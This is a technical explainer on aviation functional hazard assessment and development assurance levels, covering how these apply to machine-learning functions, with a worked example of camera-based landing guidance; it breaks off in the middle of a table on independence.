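# Functional hazard assessment and assurance levels for machine-learning functions in aviation

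## How aviation links the severity of a failure to the rigour of development

In civil aviation, a development assurance level is a grade from A (the most rigorous) to E that sets how much discipline and evidence a function's development needs. The grade depends on the worst effect that the function's loss or incorrect operation could have on the aircraft and the people aboard, not on the technology used. Before settling the design, engineers identify these effects in a functional hazard assessment (FHA), a systematic list of the function's failure conditions and their severities. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft or its occupants that results from the loss or incorrect operation of a function, such as an aircraft being unable to brake after landing.

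Two regulators and two standards bodies matter most here. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes the European Union's certification specifications and approves aircraft designs against them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the same for the United States. SAE International, a US-based engineering association, publishes the recommended practices that most manufacturers follow. EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, publishes European equivalents of many American aviation standards, which is why so many of these documents have two numbers.

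### Severity classes and probability targets

The central system safety rule for large aeroplanes is numbered 25.1309 in both US and European regulations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to comply with the rule, sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives each a tolerable frequency.

| Class | Typical effect | Tolerable frequency in words | Average probability per flight hour |
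|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
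| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew; some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ or less, for reference only |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | None |

"Multiple" fatalities means two or more. The probabilities are fleet averages, calculated by dividing the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the whole operating life of every aeroplane of the type by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. All the figures are qualified by "on the order of", and the FAA lets an applicant exceed the target for a major condition by a factor of two, and the targets for hazardous and catastrophic conditions by a factor of three. Applicants don't have to calculate anything for minor conditions.

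In an appendix, the FAA traces the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition to the airworthiness standard that British regulators drew up for Concorde in the 1960s. The regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft that met it, together with the rest of the guidance, have proved acceptably safe in service.

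No single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, however improbable the failure is. There are narrow exceptions, such as a breakage so physically implausible that any experienced engineer would rule it out. The FAA also does not accept a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

These figures apply to large aeroplanes. Small aeroplanes have different targets and their own assessment standard, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft*.

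### Failures have rates, development errors traditionally have none

A probability target is useful only if someone can estimate the probability. This is possible for random hardware failures, such as a stuck valve or a burnt-out circuit, because a manufacturer with enough service hours knows roughly how often they happen. Engineers then combine the rates. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden failure is present a thousandth of the time and a second failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, so the combined rate is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

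Development errors are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. The FAA uses "error" for these and for mistakes by flight crew and mechanics, and notes that an error may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. Suppose a programmer writes "greater than" where the requirement was "greater than or equal to". Every copy of the program contains the mistake from the first day and will misbehave whenever the two values are equal. Because such mistakes do not arise through wear or chance in individual copies, engineers have traditionally assigned them no failure rate, and the FAA restricts its probability numbers to "statistically controllable" contributors.

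Development errors can also get past the usual defence against failures, which is to install two or three of the same item. Syiad Al-Duri, a contributor to EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), noted that a failure typically affects one item at a time, whereas a development error can be present in every identical channel and cause a catastrophic condition even though no part has failed.

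A developer can remove errors from simple equipment by testing it exhaustively. EASA accepts that a component which testing and analysis can assure completely, such as a servo valve, may count as equivalent to level A without further steps. Complex equipment cannot be tested this way. A software routine with only two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at a million per second would take nearly 600,000 years. If a system exchanges data with other systems, the developer may not even be able to list the states to test.

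The substitute is development assurance, which the FAA defines as all the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Since nobody can measure how many errors remain, the regulator assesses how thoroughly the developer searched for them, and expects a more thorough search where a failure would have worse consequences.

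It is tempting to read a level as a probability in disguise, with A standing for 10⁻⁹. EASA came close to this in a 2016 proposal. It held that for development errors the objective "Extremely Improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the process, for example level A, and it wanted to list that confidence among the formal safety objectives. Airbus replied that assigning a level is not a safety objective. Boeing warned that readers might infer a relationship between the probability of a failure and the assurance level. EASA withdrew the text as too controversial, though it did not withdraw the reasoning. The safest reading is that severity leads to two separate demands, a number for random failures and a level for errors, and that neither converts into the other. A level A program comes with no promise of fewer than one error per billion hours. (Learned components do have measurable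 error rates, which complicates this; a later section takes up the matter.)

### What a level costs

The severity classifications in the FHA determine the assurance levels. A function gets level A if its malfunction could be catastrophic, while hazardous, major, minor and no-safety-effect conditions lead to levels B, C, D and E respectively. This applies when an error in one function can cause the condition by itself. When several functions or items would have to go wrong together, the standard allows some sharing of the level among them, as covered under "How assurance levels are divided among the parts of a system". The level of a function is its FDAL, and the level of the software or hardware item that implements it is an IDAL (the I stands for item).

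Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, gives flight control computer software as the typical case of level A, the highest level. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) places passenger entertainment at level E, the lowest.

For software, the requirements of each assurance level can be counted. DO-178C, the standard from the American body RTCA (EUROCAE's equivalent is ED-12C), consists largely of objectives that a project must meet and document. *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) tabulates them.

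| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives in DO-178C | Of which verification objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 43 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 41 |
| C | Major | 62 | 34 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 9 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives rises very unevenly from one level to the next. Moving up from D to C adds 36 objectives, 25 of them for verification. Moving from C to B adds only seven and from B to A only two, all for verification. The step from D to C is large partly because the objectives for verifying source code do not apply at level D or below (*A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331*, 2020). A level D team must still test the finished executable program against its high-level requirements.

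Levels A and C differ more than their numbers of objectives suggest. The level also determines how independent the people who check the work must be from the people who did it, as *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* points out, so the same objective can take more work at a higher level. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the document by which it accepts the software standard, EASA expects the applicant to satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

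*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reproduces the seven objectives that govern the first written requirements for a program. Those requirements must comply with the requirements of the larger system and trace to them. They must also be accurate and consistent, verifiable, compatible with the target computer, and in line with the project's own standards. The algorithms must be accurate. These are ordinary objectives, and the work is in producing evidence for each one that an outsider can audit.

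### One function through the chain of documents

Windshear is a sudden change of wind over a short distance, and near the ground it can reduce lift faster than the engines can restore it. A predictive windshear system detects windshear ahead of the aircraft and warns the crew. The FAA uses it to show that a system's software and interfaces may be very complex even when its potential failures are easy to list: a false alert, misleading information, or loss of the ability to predict windshear.

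The project as a whole follows SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), which EUROCAE publishes as ED-79B. It covers the path from the aircraft's functions down to the systems that carry them out, including the checks that the requirements are right and that the finished design meets them. (Regulators can lag a little behind the standards. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), still active, recognises the previous edition, ARP4754A, while the agency's 2024 circular tells readers to use the latest version.)

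The team follows SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft, Systems* (2023), or ED-135 in Europe, for the functional hazard assessment (FHA). The FHA determines how each of the three failures would affect the aeroplane, the flight crew and the other occupants in the flight phase where the effect would be worst. A false alert on final approach makes the pilots abandon a landing they could have completed, and adds to their workload at a busy moment. A silent loss of the function leaves them unwarned. The team also considers anything that reduces the effect, such as the crew's ability to notice the problem and respond in time. The team can begin the FHA before any code exists, because it concerns what the function does for the aircraft.

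Suppose the worst of the three is classified as major. This class is assumed for the example, although the FAA advises that where a non-redundant system protects against an environmental condition, any single failure that removes the protection should meet at least the criteria for major. The random failures that could cause the condition must then together stay on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or below, and the function must have level C.

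Hardware and software then follow separate standards. Electronic hardware follows DO-254 (ED-80 in Europe), which deals with design errors in devices such as complex chips. The failure rates of those devices go back to the safety team, which combines them in a fault tree, a diagram of the failures and combinations of failures that can produce a given condition. Software follows DO-178C, which has 62 objectives for level C.

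*A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) describes the sequence of development steps in DO-178C. Developers derive high-level software requirements from the system's requirements, then use those to produce a software architecture and low-level requirements. From these they write source code, which they turn into the executable code that they load into the computer. They check the output of each step against its input. For the windshear system, a system requirement to warn of dangerous windshear ahead might become a high-level requirement with a threshold and a maximum delay, then a low-level requirement for a particular filter on the radar signal, then forty lines of code.

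A reviewer can trace this chain in either direction, because every requirement must be implemented in code and every line of code must trace back to a requirement. Code without a requirement is suspect because it may do something nobody asked for. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* describes this traceability as a proxy for safety, which evaluators want to assess but cannot observe.

### Why learned behaviour strains the process

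*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by specialists from Airbus, Thales, Safran and other firms and institutes, contrasts classical algorithms, where instructions determine the behaviour, with learned ones, where data determine it. Developers therefore do not write down a learned algorithm's behaviour.

They confine themselves to offline supervised learning, as does most of the aviation work discussed here. "Supervised" means that the developers start with labelled examples, pairs (x, u) in which x is an input such as a camera image and u is the correct answer, such as the position of the runway in that image. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters θ of a function h(x; θ), often millions of them, until its outputs are as close as possible to the labels. "Offline" means that training ends before the system enters service. The parameters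 stay fixed in flight, and every aircraft with the same version carries the same function. Online learning, in which the system keeps changing in response to operational data, would undermine almost any argument made at certification, and nobody is proposing to start with it.

If a frozen model has learned to miss runways in low winter sun, every copy misses them in those conditions. This is a development error in the ordinary sense rather than a failure, whether it came from a mislabelled image or a gap in the data. The logic of assurance levels applies to it in principle, but the methods for finding such errors are a problem.

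Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, looked for places where DO-178C's approach does not work for machine learning. The first is the requirements. Nobody can specify every way a runway may look through every sensor in every light and weather, so developers use millions of images in place of the missing requirements. The developer then has to describe the conditions in which the function must work, called the operational design domain, and show that the images represent them adequately. DO-178C's objectives for requirements were not written for that task.

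Traceability between requirements and code also breaks down. A trained network is a very long arithmetic expression, and no single weight in it implements any particular requirement. A developer could still satisfy the letter of the standard by tracing the code that multiplies inputs by weights to a requirement to multiply inputs by weights. But the network's behaviour depends on the values of those weights, so the trace that evaluators rely on as a proxy no longer shows whether the software does what was intended, such as recognising a runway.

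Without this traceability, applicants also lose the usual argument that a system has no unintended behaviour. In conventional software, the absence of unexplained code is decent evidence that the program does nothing it should not. In machine learning, poor data or a poor learning process may introduce unintended responses during training, and Vidot and colleagues conclude that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent them. They do not expect offline learning to force any change in the regulations, which require only that systems perform their intended function safely in all foreseeable conditions. But they think the standards applicants use to demonstrate this lack adequate guidance.

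SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021), which EUROCAE published as ER-022, reviews existing standards for airborne and ground-based software, hardware and systems, and assesses whether they are compatible with typical machine-learning development. It also sets out what a new standard would need to allow machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical uses. SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 took on writing that standard together. EASA's concept paper on machine-learning applications lists adapting assurance frameworks to address development errors in AI-based systems as its first challenge. EASA plans to draw on the joint group's work when it completes its own means of compliance.

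## Identifying the failure conditions of a learned function

Machine learning causes far more problems for the software standards than for the functional hazard assessment (FHA), which a team can carry out before anyone decides whether a function will be programmed or learned. In an FHA, experts fill in a table listing each function, the ways it can fail, the phases of flight concerned, the effects and any mitigations. Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues point out in the NASA study *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)* that the first safety requirements and the rigour of all later checking both derive from this table. If the table is wrong, a team can meticulously verify a system against the wrong requirements and still end up with an unsafe aircraft.

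### From a function to its failure conditions

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* works through an example based on ARP4761. One function of an aircraft is to control its movement on the ground, which includes slowing down. The team lists the ways this function could fail. The aircraft might lose all or some of its braking, or brake without a command. Loss and wrong behaviour need separate entries because they cause different harm. An aircraft that cannot brake runs off the end of the runway, while one that brakes by itself during take-off may never reach flying speed.

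Next the team separates failures that the system announces to the crew ("annunciated") from those it does not ("unannunciated"). Pilots who know in the air that their brakes have failed can choose a longer runway and have fire engines waiting, but without a warning they find out only after touchdown. The effect of a failure also depends on the flight phase. The aircraft needs its brakes for taxiing, landing and a rejected take-off, but the UK Ministry of Defence lists unannunciated loss of braking only under landing and rejected take-off, where the effect is a high-speed overrun.

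The team then describes the effects on the aircraft, the crew and the other occupants, and classifies them. The FAA also includes effects on people outside the aircraft, such as ground crew. It wants each function examined alongside related ones, since two conditions that are minor or major separately may be hazardous or catastrophic together. An example is losing both the wheel brakes and the thrust reversers on the same landing.

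Identifying failure conditions relies heavily on judgement. According to Mbaye and colleagues, ARP4761A specifies what the functional hazard assessment (FHA) table must contain and gives examples, but offers very little guidance on how to identify the functions, and the list often varies with the expert who writes it. The FAA accepts service experience and engineering judgement as a basis for an FHA, but both are scarcer for a function that no aircraft has had before.

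### Why a neural network has no severity of its own

At the aeroplane level, the FAA treats failure conditions as independent of how designers implement the functions. In air traffic management, functional hazard assessment methods also start from a description of the system's high-level functions, such as the one in an operational concept document. *Functional Hazard Assessment* (2015) places the first assessment in the phase when engineers are still defining the system.

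Replacing the program in a brake controller with a neural network does not change the severity of a failure to stop, because the same overrun has the same effects whichever caused it. Even extremely high accuracy does not justify a lower severity class, because accuracy affects only how often the aircraft fails to stop. The difficulty of predicting what the network will do is a reasonable worry, but it concerns the likelihood of errors and should be addressed through assurance of the network and limits on its use, rather than a higher severity class.

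*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) applies the traditional FHA unchanged to a vision-based landing system. Its illustrative table lists runway detection, the learned function, alongside conventional functions. The table classes an erroneous pitch angle as catastrophic and a failure to detect the runway as major. The detector gets the lower class because it does not move the controls directly and because conventional systems bound and monitor its output. The table is notional and has only one row for the detector, so it leaves out the case in which the detector reports a runway in the wrong place. That omission would matter in a real FHA, as the example below shows.

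In the system-level FHA, the next level down, engineers study how the design carries out each function, and the FAA expects them to look for behaviour with unintended safety consequences. A neural network can therefore add failure conditions to the table, although it cannot change the severity of those already listed.

### A constructed example: landing guidance from cameras

The system described here is fictitious, though several companies have worked on similar ones. Visible-light and infrared cameras in the aircraft's nose photograph the ground ahead. A trained network finds the corners of the runway in each image, and conventional software uses them to calculate how far the aircraft is left or right of the correct approach path and how far above or below it. The cockpit displays show the result, and the autopilot uses it to steer the aircraft to touchdown. Airlines use the system at airports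 without a radio landing aid, including in haze and darkness, when the pilots may not see the runway clearly until the last few seconds.

The function provides guidance to the runway during approach and landing. A failure is most serious in the final part of the approach, below about 200 feet. Three failure conditions are enough here.

| Failure condition | Aircraft | Crew | Occupants | Severity |
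|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading guidance: wrong, but normal in appearance, with no alert | Touches down short of the runway or beside it | Have no reason to intervene until too late | Multiple deaths possible | Catastrophic |
| Unannounced loss: guidance disappears, with no alert | Continues towards the ground without guidance; large loss of safety margin | Must notice the absence themselves, then climb away late and under great pressure | Serious injuries possible to a few people | Hazardous |
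| Announced loss: guidance disappears and an alert sounds | Climbs away with a reduced margin | Fly an unplanned go-around and find another way to land | Discomfort, possibly injuries | Major |

On severity alone, these conditions would call for levels A, B and C respectively.

If the guidance stopped updating but the display kept showing the last values, the failure would belong in the row for misleading guidance, because the crew would see a normal-looking display that was increasingly wrong. Classifying unannounced loss as hazardous also needs justification. For a hazardous condition of this kind, the FAA expects an applicant to show that the remaining capabilities of the aircraft and crew will keep it from becoming catastrophic. Here, the applicant would have to show that pilots who notice the missing guidance late can still climb away.

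An unannounced loss consists of two events, a loss of guidance and a failure of the alert. The FAA treats the loss of an alert as a separate failure condition, and classifies it as major unless the applicant can show otherwise, because it leaves the crew less able to cope. It also wants applicants to assess false alerts. A complete FHA for this system would have rows for lost alerts, false alerts, and combinations with other systems.

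The team also needs to define numerically how large an error counts as wrong. Suppose a runway is 45 metres wide and an aircraft's outermost wheels are 8 metres apart. If the aircraft touches down parallel to the centreline but more than 22.5 − 4 = 18.5 metres to one side of it, a wheel is off the runway. The team would set its limit well below that figure. It would also specify how long an error must last, because one bad image among many per second hardly moves the aircraft, but several seconds of consistent error can take it off the runway.

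### What learning adds to the list

A radio receiver that loses its transmitter usually has no signal, which is easy to detect and announce. A network trained to mark the four corners of a runway may mark four corners in almost any picture, even one of a straight road, unless its designers give it a way to reject pictures. Its wrong outputs have the same format as its right ones and may look just as plausible. They can also appear suddenly, because a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. Durand and colleagues call this local instability a major failure mode of learned models. The severities in the table's three rows stay the same, but more kinds of fault now lead to the catastrophic condition.

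A learned function can fail without any fault in the equipment. For example, a network trained on images of dry and wet runways may receive images of a runway after heavy snow. The camera and processor work, and the network calculates exactly what its weights dictate, but the input lies outside the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned part. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain of the larger system, and notes that failed or limited sensors, or a shift in operating conditions, can take inputs outside either one. It expects applicants to detect such inputs and keep the system safe, tasks that fall largely to monitors.

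An FHA copes fairly well with errors that occur when nothing has failed, because it starts from the incorrect guidance the aircraft receives and doesn't need a list of causes. The aircraft lands in the same wrong place whether snow or a broken lens caused the error. The difficulty comes later, when engineers search for causes, because they are used to looking for failed parts and faulty code. Mbaye and colleagues want assessments of highly automated aircraft to include hazards that arise without a failure, from disturbances and from interactions between a system and its surroundings. They admit that this makes the set of hazards large, and that designers may lack the necessary information early in a project.

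The search for failure conditions also depends on a good description of the operating conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on defining the two domains and tracing them to the neural networks inside the learned part.

Another problem is deciding what the correct output would have been. Requirements may not fully capture learned behaviour, a difficulty that EASA (2026) also raised in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. In the landing example, the requirement sets a maximum error in metres. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways, and the network locates the left one to within a few centimetres when the air traffic controller has cleared the aircraft to land on the right one. The image recognition is excellent, but the guidance is misleading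 and could lead to a collision with another aircraft. The team therefore has to define the failure condition relative to the runway the crew intend to use, which the image does not show.

Learned functions also tend to take over work that people used to do. If a pilot failed to find the runway by eye, the industry treated it as human error and addressed it through training and licensing, so no system's FHA had a row for it. Mbaye and colleagues describe the same transfer for severe weather, where avoidance may become a function of the aircraft. The severity of a failure may then depend heavily on where the aircraft operates. Losing an unmanned aircraft over a city would probably endanger more people than losing it over farmland, so an FHA for one mission may be wrong for another.

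### The steps that EASA changes

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, which came out in March 2024, keeps the familiar sequence. The applicant performs an FHA in the context of the concept of operations (a description of how people will use the system), sets safety objectives, sketches an architecture, allocates assurance levels, derives safety requirements and verifies the result. EASA then proposes nine "anticipated means of compliance" for the activities specific to AI. None of the nine concerns the FHA itself. They cover the following work:

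- allocating assurance levels down to the ML constituent, that is, the trained model or models together with their input and output processing;
- choosing performance metrics that give information about the constituent's reliability;
- analysing and mitigating exposure to inputs outside the two domains;
- listing the sources of uncertainty and classifying them;
- assessing the effects of those uncertainties and reducing them;
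- establishing the constituent's failure modes and the means of detecting them;
- relating the performance metrics to the probability of those failure modes;
- allowing for the gap between performance on the development data and performance on new data;
- verifying that the finished system meets its safety requirements, including those for independence.

The two items on measured performance raise enough difficulties to need a section of their own ("Assurance levels and measured error rates").

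EASA uses the standard division of uncertainty into epistemic and aleatory. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a lack of snow-covered runways in the training images, and more data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as camera noise or sloppily placed labels, and some of it remains however much data the developer collects. EASA addresses epistemic uncertainty through learning assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the data and training. It wants applicants to reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as practicable and assess what remains at the level of the whole system. In the landing example, that means working out how far camera noise could push the aircraft off its path.

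In MOC-SA-01-6, a two-line item on failure modes, EASA asks the applicant to establish a taxonomy of constituent failures and to evaluate the possible failure modes and the means of detecting each, but it does not supply a taxonomy. A draft handbook from ECSS (2023), the European body for space standards, does include a failure mode taxonomy for machine learning, along with a sample table for analysing failure modes and their effects.

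A failure mode of the constituent differs from a failure condition of the aircraft, and the analysis has to connect the two. A simple version for the landing system might look like this (both the system and the entries are hypothetical).

| Constituent failure mode | Possible cause | Possible means of detection | Failure condition if undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output | The processor stops | A timer that expires | Unannounced loss |
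| Runway missed | Low sun hides the markings | Navigation data showing that a runway should be in view | Unannounced loss |
| Wrong object located | A road or taxiway resembles the runway | Comparison with the runway's mapped position | Misleading guidance |
| Right runway, wrong position | Snow covers one edge | Comparison with the runway's known width and length | Misleading guidance |
| Output too late | The processor is overloaded | Time stamps on the images | Misleading guidance |

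If detection works in time and triggers an alert, each of these modes becomes an announced loss and its severity drops to major. Otherwise, three of the five are catastrophic. The detection column therefore probably deserves more of the team's effort than the list of modes, and whoever writes it should watch for entries that overstate what a check can detect. For instance, comparing the output with a map will not reveal an error in the map.

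EASA's other change is to continue the assessment after the aircraft enters service. The applicant decides in advance which data to record, and sets target values and thresholds to check whether the design assumptions still hold. For the landing system, the data might include how often crews meet conditions outside the ODD or disconnect the guidance. EASA suggests rerunning the original analysis with in-service data to see whether safety margins have shrunk.

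Issue 2 is not binding, and EASA has since published two further proposals. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for its first detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Regulatory staff at the training company CAE, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, read the proposal as requiring a risk assessment that covers both traditional failure modes and new AI-specific hazards. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment, which extends it to further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

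### Whether an override justifies a lower severity

A manufacturer might argue that misleading landing guidance is at worst hazardous, or even only major, because pilots can disconnect the guidance at any time and a competent crew will see that something is wrong and climb away.

The argument is legitimate, because the FAA lists the crew's ability to recognise a failure and reduce its effects among the factors that can lower severity. The example already relies on this ability, since announced loss is only major because the pilots respond to the alert by going around. Under the FAA's conditions, however, crew action must not replace appropriate design. The applicant must also verify that the system provides the indications on which the crew depend, that pilots will recognise them, and that pilots can reasonably be expected to act successfully in the time available.

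At 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope, an aircraft descends about 12 feet per second, so at 100 feet it is roughly eight seconds from the ground. If the guidance begins to drift sideways at that point, the aircraft needs to drift only a little over 2 metres per second to be 18 metres off the centreline at touchdown. At 140 knots, that is a change of direction of less than two degrees. The failure condition is by definition undetected, so there is no alert and the displays show the aircraft exactly on course. In haze, the pilots' only other evidence is a runway they have barely begun to see, and they need some of the eight seconds to decide and some to stop the descent. On these figures, the failure condition should still be classified as catastrophic.

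Over-reliance further weakens the crew's override as a safeguard. EASA warns that operators may trust an AI system's output too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. A crew that has watched the guidance work perfectly on hundreds of approaches has good reason to trust it on the next one, and is therefore less likely to override it if it is wrong.

A manufacturer could strengthen its case by limiting the system to clear daylight, with the runway in full view throughout the approach. The pilots would then have an independent source of information and much longer to use it. The FAA would expect pilots and human factors specialists to review the claim, and might also expect simulator or flight tests to confirm it. If the claim held up, the view out of the window and the extra time might justify a lower class. The override would not be the reason,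 because the pilots already had it before these limits were added.

The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew will succeed. The applicant therefore either gets full credit for the crew's intervention or has to change the design or the task, and the calculation has no natural way to represent a crew that would catch the error nine times in ten. The result depends heavily on the assumed response time. The FAA revised its guidance in 2024 partly to carry out Congress's instruction, in a law passed after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, that applicants clearly document such response times.

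The FAA also tells applicants to consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. If the result would be severe, the rule may require the system to give the crew the information they need, through an alert unless the aircraft's behaviour makes the problem obvious. The manufacturer that began by relying on the pilot may therefore have to build a detector for misleading guidance. The detector would make undetected errors rarer by turning some of them into losses of guidance that are announced to the crew, but any errors it missed would still be classified as catastrophic.

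EASA's AI levels can be mistaken for a measure of criticality. A system is Level 2A if it makes and carries out decisions automatically while the user monitors all of them and can override any of them. EASA gives the example of a pilot who goes around although the system has decided to continue an automatic landing. The AI level helps determine which of EASA's objectives apply, but criticality is a separate input, and a Level 2A system can still have a catastrophic failure condition.

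## How assurance levels are divided among the parts of a system

In the landing example, misleading guidance could be catastrophic, so the guidance function needs level A. A manufacturer that doubts it can develop a trained network to level A might add a conventional monitor to catch the network's errors and ask to develop the network to a lower level. ARP4754's rules for dividing a level this way apply equally to programmed and learned parts.

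### Functions, items and failure sets

Engineers assign levels to both functions and items. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), following ED-79B, defines a function as an intended behaviour, however it is implemented, and an item as a bounded set of hardware or software elements analysed as a unit. For example, guiding the aircraft to the runway is a function, while the program that calculates the deviation from the approach path is an item. The function's level (FDAL) sets the rigour of the work on aircraft and system requirements, and the item's level (IDAL) sets the rigour of the work under DO-178C or DO-254. Roughly, the FDAL addresses errors in the requirements, and the IDAL addresses errors in implementing them.

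Before dividing a level, engineers need to know which parts would have to go wrong together. A functional failure set is a minimal group of functions or items, called members, whose errors or failures together produce a given failure condition. The group is minimal in that the condition would not occur if any one member behaved correctly. Engineers can read these sets off a fault tree, where they are called minimal cut sets (Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, 2015).

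In *Generation of Model-Based Safety Arguments from Automatically Allocated Safety Integrity Levels*, Sorokos (2017) works through a system of four items, here renamed P, Q, R and S. P and Q both feed R, which can work with either input. The system needs both R and S to produce its output, so the failure sets are {R}, {S} and {P, Q}. If the system's failure is hazardous, R and S must each have level B, because either can cause that failure alone. Only P and Q can share the level, because both must fail to cause it.

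### The two options

Beland presented the allocation rules at an FAA conference in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), while SAE and EUROCAE were still drafting them. This is a condensed version of his table.

| Failure condition | One member, or members that are not independent | Several independent members, option 1 | Several independent members, option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, the others no lower than C | Two at B, any others no lower than C |
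| Hazardous | B | One at B, the others no lower than D | Two at C, any others no lower than D |
| Major | C | One at C, the others according to their own effects | Two at D, any others according to their own effects |
| Minor | D | One at D, the others according to their own effects | All according to their own effects |
| No safety effect | E | E | E |

In the four-item system, P and Q could therefore have levels B and D, D and B, or C and C. (Sorokos also lists an allocation with R at level C, but this appears to be a slip, since R is the only member of its set.)

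Sorokos and colleagues express the rules of the published ARP4754A as a formula, numbering the levels from A = 4 down to E = 0. If the failure condition requires level *k*, either one member must have at least *k* and the rest at least *k* − 2, or two members must have at least *k* − 1 and the rest at least *k* − 2. Anything below zero counts as E. For a catastrophic condition (*k* = 4), a pair of members therefore needs at least A and C (4 and 2) or B and B (3 and 3). For a hazardous condition (*k* = 3), the pair needs at least B and D (3 and 1) or C and C (2 and 2).

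These values match Beland's draft, so the committees seem to have kept them when they finished SAE's *ARP4754A Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010). They changed the names from "DvAL" and "DsAL" in Beland's slides to FDAL and IDAL in the published standard.

Revision B does not seem to have changed the rules either. *Release of ARP4754B* (Balashova, 2024) reports that the principles of level assignment stayed the same and that the detailed procedure moved to ARP4761A. There it is part of the preliminary system safety assessment, in which engineers test a proposed design against the hazards from the FHA (Jama Software, *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*). EASA's memorandum lists the gaps between the two revisions that applicants should consider, and level allocation is not among them. This is only weak evidence, because the memorandum does not cover the safety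 assessment process.

The rules also have some regulatory standing. A commenter on EASA's 2016 proposal asked the agency to state that applicants could still use the options for lower levels. EASA replied that its text already allowed applicants to consider system architecture when assigning levels.

### Limits on the reduction

The formula leaves out one condition from Beland's table. Under option 1, each additional member's level must match the most severe effect an error in that member could have, across all the failure conditions it contributes to. Levels C and D are minimums that apply even if the individual effect is milder. If an error in one member could cause a hazardous condition by itself, that member needs level B, even if the other member already has level A.

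The formula gives the same answer if engineers apply it to each failure condition in turn. A part that can cause a hazardous condition alone is a single-member set, so it gets level B for that condition. Its final level is the highest that any of its sets requires. Allocation is laborious on a real aircraft because one item may belong to many sets. Sorokos and colleagues estimate that finding a suitable allocation can mean evaluating hundreds of thousands of possibilities. They built a tool to search for the cheapest allocation, as Bieber, Delmas and Seguin had done earlier in *DALculus*.

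Another limit applies when a team divides a level more than once. Suppose it splits a level A function into two level B functions, then each of those into two level C parts. Only four level C parts would then protect against a catastrophic failure. To prevent this, Beland's notes to the table require the team to stay in the row for the original failure condition however many times it subdivides. In the catastrophic row, every failure set must still contain at least one member at level A or two at level B.

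Integrating the parts still requires the full assurance level. For a catastrophic condition, Beland requires level A for the overall integration process even if both members have level B. He told the conference that two level Bs "don't easily make a Level A function", because engineers must still develop and integrate the aircraft and system functions at level A.

### Two kinds of independence

All of this assumes that the members are independent, which the standard defines in two ways. Functional independence means that the members have different functions and requirements, so one wrong or misread requirement does not affect them all. Item development independence means that the items have different designs, so they do not share a design error or a fault introduced by a shared programming language or development tool.

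Neither kind of independence implies the other. Two teams might write separate programs from the same specification. The programs could have item development independence, but both will be wrong if the specification gives the wrong runway width. Conversely, two functions with different requirements might run on the same model of computer, and a design error in its processor could disable both.

Functional independence allows engineers to divide the FDALs, and item development independence allows them to divide the IDALs. Beland describes four cases.

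| Functional independence | Item development independence | FDALs | IDALs |
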